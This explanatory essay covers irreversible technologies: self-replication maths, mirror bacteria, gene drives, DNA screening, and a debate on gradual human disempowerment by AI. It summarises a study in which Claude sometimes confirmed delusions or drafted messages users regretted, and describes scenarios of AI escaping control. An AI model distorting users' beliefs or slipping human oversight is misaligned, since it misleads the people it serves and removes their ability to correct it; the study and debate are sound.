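An organism that can survive in the wild can become impossible to recall after a single release, because it makes copies of itself. By contrast, an engineer can usually remove a faulty software update, and an exchange can cancel a trade.

In 1995, scientists in Australia were testing a rabbit virus on Wardang Island, off the southern coast, to see whether it was a suitable way to control feral rabbits. The virus reached the mainland before they had finished, probably on flying insects. The government authorised releases across the country the following year, but by then it could not have kept the virus out.

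### Growth and its limits

A population that doubles every week grows 2ⁿ-fold in n weeks. A government that responds after six weeks faces 64 times the original population. One that takes 26 weeks faces

2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times.

Acting late also achieves less. Killing 99.9999% of the population in week 26 would still leave about 67 times the original number, and the population would return to its peak 20 weeks later.

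Nothing grows like this for long. In the standard model of a population with limited resources,

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K),

where N is the size of the population, g is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest number the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and stops as N approaches K. Predators and parasites can stop it sooner. An infection also runs out of hosts: if each case would cause two more in a population without immunity, the outbreak starts to shrink once more than half the population is immune.

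Small populations can die out by chance, too. Suppose an escaped cell has a 60% chance of dividing and a 40% chance of dying, and its descendants have the same chances. One cell's line will die out two times in three. If ten cells escape, the chance that all ten lines die out is below 2%.

These limits end the growth without undoing the release. Australia's rabbit virus stopped spreading explosively long ago, but it is still there.

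### Joy, Drexler and Bostrom

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened human survival. Destructive self-replication worried him most, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying device can become many. Joy also feared that the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

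The nanotechnology part of this fear came from Eric Drexler. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this "grey goo". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the idea had hampered rational debate. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories could build things molecule by molecule more simply and efficiently without self-copying machines. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but no longer thought the industry would need to build them.

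His reassurance does not apply to biology. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology pointed out that grey goo would need five capabilities in one tiny device: moving around, protecting itself, breaking down whatever it found, building copies from the pieces, and carrying the instructions for all this. Bacteria already have all five, though engineers are far from combining them in a machine.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) generalises the argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technological development, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop individuals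 before they act, no authority can solve serious global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause harm. One of his examples is do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions.

Some invented numbers show why ease of use matters so much. Suppose one person in a million would use such a tool to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 people are able to use it, the chance that at least one of them would is

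1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If automated biology enables a million people to release a change that cannot be recalled, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With ten million people it is almost certain, even though people are no more malicious than before.

Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and he considers ubiquitous surveillance as one way to do the policing. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. The warning is reasonable, because a world government that watched everybody could be as hard to undo as the technologies it was meant to contain. It applies less to narrower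 controls, such as checks on who can buy dangerous DNA.

### Virus genomes designed with Evo

Evo is a family of language models trained on DNA instead of text. They are narrow systems that produce sequences on request and pursue no aims of their own. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team first released its results in 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026.

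The team started with ΦX174, a natural bacteriophage with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes, and software discarded the less promising ones. The team then made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The 16 differed from every known natural phage, and some competed well with natural relatives. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed.

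This could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It also shows that a narrow model can help people make a working, self-copying thing that does something its natural relatives did not do in the same test. Making larger organisms would be a much bigger step, since an ordinary gut bacterium's genome is more than 800 times as long as ΦX174's.

The main safeguard was the choice of ΦX174, a virus that researchers have worked with safely for decades. Its host is a harmless laboratory strain, and the new phages infected only that host. Evo's training data also excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Excluding them offers limited protection when anyone can download and modify a model, and another team could choose a different virus.

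### From a design to an organism

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined how much such tools could help somebody cause harm. The report expects AI to speed up biological discovery greatly when researchers combine it with experiments. But the models depend on existing experimental data. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures determined in laboratories. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on what makes a virus dangerous, and the report rates current models as limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease.

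The March 2025 report also concluded that no existing tool could design an entirely new virus. Evo's phages appeared six months later. King and colleagues started from a natural template, so the phages do not flatly contradict that conclusion, but they show how quickly such an assessment can become outdated. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the Academies' announcement of the report, stresses the need for continued monitoring.

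The phage project also supports the sceptics. About 95% of the designs failed even after software had picked the best, and only laboratory work could show which ones worked. Somebody had to pay for the DNA, and skilled staff had to turn it into living viruses and measure what they did. Self-driving laboratories may eventually reduce the need for skill, though existing ones still depend on people to prepare and repair them. No laboratory can fully test how an organism would behave in the wild, so people would have to release it, and lose control of it, to get the knowledge that Collingridge thought they needed.

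These obstacles hinder individuals and small groups much more than a well-funded laboratory whose skilled staff believe that what they are making is safe.

### Mirror life

Some such laboratories did have a dangerous goal, creating mirror bacteria, and their scientists gave it up. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody yet knows how to make one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because too many molecules would have to change at once.

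In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. Natural phages could not infect them, and many of the predators that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Several of the usual limits on population growth would therefore be missing. Mirror bacteria would still need food they could use, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and many environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

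The researchers infer this from known biology and say their analysis is necessarily uncertain. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

Mirror bacteria could be made to depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that once a contained version existed, other people could make one without it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. The scientists therefore recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to make mirror organisms, but that research continue on individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses and cannot reproduce.

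Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their group knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined their call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks.

Stopping was easy partly because the two signatories put the technology 10 to 30 years away, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave states a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Mirror bacteria seem to offer no large strategic or civilian benefit. A laboratory that broke this agreement would therefore gain little, unlike a firm in Critch's production web, which pulled ahead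 of its rivals by dropping its safeguards. For now, the agreement can hold without much enforcement.

Rules on mirror life have come more slowly than scientific agreement. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the main British research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse, and it quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also finds prevention harder than scientists' near-unanimous agreement would suggest.

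It is hard to decide where to limit research on mirror molecules, because useful work on them also brings mirror life closer. Some scientists would set the limit at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would build a mirror cell's proteins, according to the WHO (2026). A brief from the UN's scientific advisers, carried by the United Nations University, proposes a global forum to define such limits. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start now on the measures that take longest, such as legislation and treaties, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

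### Gene drives

Restraint is harder to justify when a technology is meant to spread and could save many lives by doing so. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself into the matching chromosome, so nearly all of a parent's offspring inherit it, rather than the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

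Let w be the share of gene copies in a population that lack the drive. If the animals mate at random, the drive always copies itself and carrying it does no harm, then in each generation

new w = w².

If the drive starts at 1% of copies, w is 0.99. After nine generations w is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so the drive makes up more than 99% of copies. Mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year. Real drives would spread less neatly, because wild populations are scattered and can evolve resistance.

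In 2014 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to build gene drives in many species. They published the idea before building one so that others could debate it first. The next year, researchers from competing laboratories jointly recommended several layers of confinement for experiments. Esvelt later regretted having suggested self-spreading drives for conservation, and warned that releasing one would be much like introducing an invasive species. He also signed the warning on mirror life. By 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive in the wild.

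Researchers have since designed drives with built-in limits. A "daisy-chain" drive has several linked parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it gradually disappears through ordinary inheritance. The second part then stops spreading, and eventually the whole drive does too. Other designs spread only if carriers exceed a certain share of the population. In principle, people could reverse such a drive by releasing enough ordinary animals to bring carriers back below that share.

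Limiting a gene drive's spread also limits its benefits. A drive that runs out has to be released repeatedly, which is expensive across a continent. Self-spreading drives are attractive for malaria control because they avoid this expense. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a government that released a self-spreading drive would in effect be deciding for its neighbours too. A limited drive at least lets one country try the technology while leaving others a choice.

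### Screening DNA orders in late 2026

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening gives society a chance to intervene before an organism exists, when intervention is most likely to work.

The United States made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027.

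The new policy is stricter than the old one. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, who have to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the old system relied largely on suppliers' assurances. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

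But the policy covers only people who take federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds no single federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties, except for a programme covering certain listed agents and toxins.

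In this field, the companies under competitive pressure are asking for regulation. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that major American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. Bipartisan bills are before the Senate and the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier and has NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which may not appear on lists of known dangers.

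DNA companies also sell across borders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States. This would work best on suppliers that want American customers. Others could keep selling unscreened DNA, and an organism made from it would not be confined to the country that allowed the sale.

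## Whether people keep control of institutions once their work is not needed

Nobody can recapture a self-spreading organism once it escapes, but gradual disempowerment would be slower and would give people many chances to change course. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose the power to use those chances once their work is not needed, since that need is largely why firms and governments respond to them.

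Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of a software explosion, agrees that most people could lose their influence. But if AI systems do what their owners want, he expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials, and he sees no convincing way for them to lose it too. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough.

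Whether everyone loses power or a few people gain it, the result might look much the same to somebody outside the ruling group, but the two outcomes call for different precautions. Limits on automation might help if everyone is losing power. If a few people are gaining it, stopping a small group from commanding all the obedient machines is more urgent. Somebody in that group could still foresee a dangerous technology and stop it, but everyone else would depend on that person wanting to.

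Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Jan Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI systems do what their developers want and approve of, and handle conflicts between those wants reasonably well. It would fail only if alignment meant something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson thinks the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger. He also doubts that middling alignment would last, since companies could use millions of AI researchers to improve it. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects safer systems to stay less productive than riskier ones, so competition would keep firms from using safety methods they already had.

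### Who would own the machines

Davidson's economic argument is that if AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce is income for the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't change this, because an owner can let AI systems run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep adding copies until pay fell to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

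David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that competition does not stop today's companies from making profits and reinvesting them. Suppose people control 90% of capital, and firms that no person effectively controls have the other 10%. Both earn 10% a year. People spend half their return and reinvest the rest, while the firms reinvest everything. After 50 years, the firms have over half of all capital. This result depends on those firms existing at the start. Competition alone would not create them, but a law that let AI systems own property might, and so might shareholders who stopped paying attention.

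Kulveit's main economic reply is that property depends on the state. Davidson objects that it already does, and asks why that dependence would increase. Duvenaud answers that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Owning shares may not bring influence either, even if it brings profit. Duvenaud observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that public shareholders would have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

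Taxation would have to change as well. *Position* uses a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but under 6% when capital receives 94%. Governments would then have to tax capital or consumption instead, but multinational companies can already avoid tax by moving their software and patents to affiliates in low-tax countries. *Position* therefore proposes taxing AI where people use it.

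Davidson also suggests that the state give everyone a sum of money once and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. The aim is to avoid relying on a new political decision each year. This would make people's income more secure in ordinary times, but it would not protect them from a government that no longer needed them and decided to repeal the law.

### Who shapes what people want

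Even if machines make most films, songs and news, Davidson expects people to remain the buyers, and so to decide which ones succeed. Some people would fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as some do now, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what buyers ask for. He points out that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, can influence what some of the world's richest people believe. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Duvenaud finds little comfort in that, because the owners would often be shareholders in companies competing for attention, and such companies already publish clickbait.

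One reader of the exchange was more hopeful. The reader argued that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions partly because few other writers were as witty, and that AI would make wit abundant. If groups that favour human control funded only 1% of cultural production, they might still produce something as entertaining as anything from the other side, and people could then choose the message they preferred. This seems plausible for entertainment, but it is less reassuring about subjects on which people prefer flattery to the truth.

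### Whom a government's AI serves

Davidson finds it hardest to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power to systems that obey them. These leaders could coordinate because there are few of them. Aligned AI advisers would warn them of a coming loss of power, and they would have strong reasons to listen.

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control states and large companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and he expects an institution's AI to do the same. If the United States government's AI systems were loyal to the government as an institution, officials would approve decisions they had no practical way to change. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not notice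 the problem and change the AI's goals, or why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

A loyal system could serve those purposes and still leave people with little control. A health ministry's AI might improve treatment every year while making it harder for a minister to set different priorities, since any change would look worse on the ministry's own measures. Davidson might not object, because he thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned and more capable system could be a grave mistake. He compares it to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He is arguing that people might be better off without control, which is different from arguing that they would keep it.

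Krueger replies that the leaders may fail to cooperate because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains. They may also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI is unconstrained. Each leader who accepts gains an advantage in the meantime, which pressures the others to accept too.

In a thought experiment from the same debate, the people at one company tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, while the people at a rival company give the same order but insist on staying in charge. The company without the restriction seems likely to win, and then nobody is in charge. The counterargument is that the rival's AI could compete in the same way, with people keeping only the final say over how to use the winnings. Keeping people alive in the meantime would be cheap, since feeding everyone in the world costs around 1%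 of GDP.

The disagreement is partly about whether human control costs something once or every year. If a company loses 20% of its strength while it makes its AI trustworthy, and then grows as fast as its rival, it remains four-fifths as large. If staying in charge slows its growth by 2% a year, then after a century it has

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of its rival's strength. Nobody has measured this cost for an AI company. Companies could begin to by recording how much time and profit they lose when people review or overrule automated decisions.

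### Kings who kept the title

Kulveit supports his view of institutions with an analogy to the British monarchy. The state still does a great deal in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these organisations collected and could spend the money, but the king now has neither power.

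Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power through gradual drift. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II defied it and was replaced by a successor who accepted limits. The American colonies broke away in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to these kings. On this reading, the matching AI scenario is a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender elsewhere, which is much closer to losing control to AGI than to gradual disempowerment.

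The objection is right about the largest changes, though some powers did lapse through disuse. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. The right to refuse still exists, but after three centuries a monarch could hardly use it.

A more serious problem with the analogy is that Parliament wanted the kings' power for itself, and had leverage because kings needed it to raise taxes. Obedient AI systems would have no interests of their own, so the challenger would have to be another group of people or an institution whose routines nobody could change. The history of kings therefore shows how a title can outlast the power behind it, but it gives little support to the idea that everyone could lose power without anyone trying to take it. It fits Davidson's forecast at least as well, since power passed from some people to others.

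### States that live on rents

Evidence from oil states is more directly relevant to ordinary citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes much the same argument about the state as Kulveit and colleagues, and applies it to companies too. Laine's earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, stresses that inequality is not the only worry, because those already in power would also become harder to remove. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad.

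The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals can harm the countries that have them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political part of this idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. So were exports of other minerals, but not exports of other commodities, such as crops. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income usually goes to them first, while a government can collect money from a mine or an oil well that needs few workers.

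Ross found at least limited support for three explanations:

- Rentier effect: the government taxes people lightly and spends freely on its supporters, so fewer people demand a say.
- Repression effect: the government can afford stronger security forces.
- Modernisation effect: growth from oil does not bring the social changes, such as more education and specialised work, that tend to produce democracy.

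A decade later, Haber and Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, because countries with oil may differ from others in many ways that researchers cannot observe. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only 8 seemed to fit the pattern of a resource curse. In 19, more resource income went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

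Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. For most of the period since 1800, oil hardly mattered to any government. No country produced even $100 worth per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

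From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil states, the difference was fivefold. They also found a flaw in comparing each country only with its own past, because many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but by much less than the rest of the world.

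Oil income has a real but modest effect on democracy. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, or by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They think these models understate the effect because they mix autocracies with democracies. Even so, they estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in scores within the autocracies it affects. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) also finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

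Andersen and Ross mention in passing that oil helps to keep autocracies in place but has no average effect on existing democracies. This may be the most useful finding for thinking about AI. Norway was the sixteenth most oil-reliant state in Ross's 2001 list, with fuel exports worth 13% of GDP, and it remained a democracy. Citizens who already have strong institutions when oil money arrives seem able to keep them.

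But Norwegians also kept working, paying taxes and joining unions. Oil replaced part of the state's income but not the people who run hospitals or serve in the police. AI might replace both, which has not happened in any oil state. The evidence therefore supports Drago and Laine's concern about autocracies, and it is somewhat reassuring about democracies that come to depend less on workers. It does not show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people at all.

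The history of oil also suggests that it matters who collects the money. Most AI revenue now goes to companies, much as oil profits once did. Taxing these companies heavily would put a government closer to the position of the oil states after 1974. Sending the money directly to citizens, as in Davidson's scheme, might help avoid this.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Davidson's argument relies on people wanting truthful advice, and there is now some evidence on how people use AI advisers. *Who's in Charge?*, released in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

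In the study, a person is disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Researchers can seldom tell a person's true values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for these problems. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion, and severe potential to distort their actions if they handed many personal decisions over to Claude.

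One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Evidence that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and evidence of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people would never return to the conversation to report what happened. Even at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality.

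Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software development.

User ratings are more worrying for Davidson's argument. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but approval was below average where users had acted against their values. People seem to notice bad advice more readily when they regret acting on it than when it has misled them about the facts. If companies train models on such ratings, the market may not supply the truthful advisers that Davidson expects.

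However, training does not have to follow the ratings so closely. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be the models, a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss their troubles. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. It also covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately.

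Its evidence about institutions is indirect. Conversations can show that some people hand over personal judgements to an AI and like the result, which makes it more believable that officials might do the same. But a government could stop listening to its citizens even if every one of them had sensible conversations with an AI, so this evidence cannot show whether a ministry still does what voters want. A better test would be to follow decisions inside an organisation and record how often people overrule the AI, whether the organisation then carries out their choice, and what they lose by doing so.

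### Whether people would resist

Davidson also argues that a slow loss of control is less worrying because it would be visible as it happened, so people could respond with a better understanding of the problem than they have today and with more capable AI to help. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out public opposition, and points to earlier technologies that caused organised resistance.

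The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has so far included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier groups. Workers may also turn against AI if they wrongly blame it for layoffs that a manager's mistakes caused.

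He expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to defend it, and people who have lost work or independence to oppose it. The outcome could differ between countries. The European Union's welfare systems might soften the shock, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and public discussion of it. He thinks this makes a single, worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

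Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". People expect a technological turning point and react so strongly that they redirect AI development before it arrives, so predicting an intelligence explosion could help prevent one.

The historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that societies which survived earlier technologies may simply have been lucky. Gradual disempowerment could also continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and by then the police might have the AI surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

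### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

By late 2026, people were resisting in ways that the smoothest scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

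Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is aimed at the research loop. If a laboratory that puts each new model to work at once would produce a successor in six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine months and slow the loop by a third. Three months is also a short time for a government to act, judging by how long the UN's scientific panel on AI took to publish its first brief.

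Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because expensive tests and evaluators burden a small rival more than a company that already employs safety staff. But a rule can benefit the firm that proposes it and still be useful. Better tests of the plan would be whether its thresholds spare small developers and whether the government's evaluators are independent of the companies.

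Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to go much further. According to Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

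The companies also face legal obstacles to slowing down together. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

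The lawsuit complicates Davidson's expectation that a few leaders could easily coordinate. These leaders agreed in public that development should slow, and customers took their companies to court. Competition law exists for good reasons, since firms that agree to hold back a product can also raise its price. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

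These events are encouraging for Jedlička because people noticed a danger and tried to act while most human work was still necessary. But as of early December 2026, neither the bill nor Amodei's plan had become law. The events of 2026 show at most that opposition exists and has support inside the industry.

The timing of the employees' letter also matters. The more than a thousand AI workers who signed it have influence with their employers partly because the companies would struggle to replace them. If agents take over most of the research, a similar letter with just as many signatures could have much less influence.
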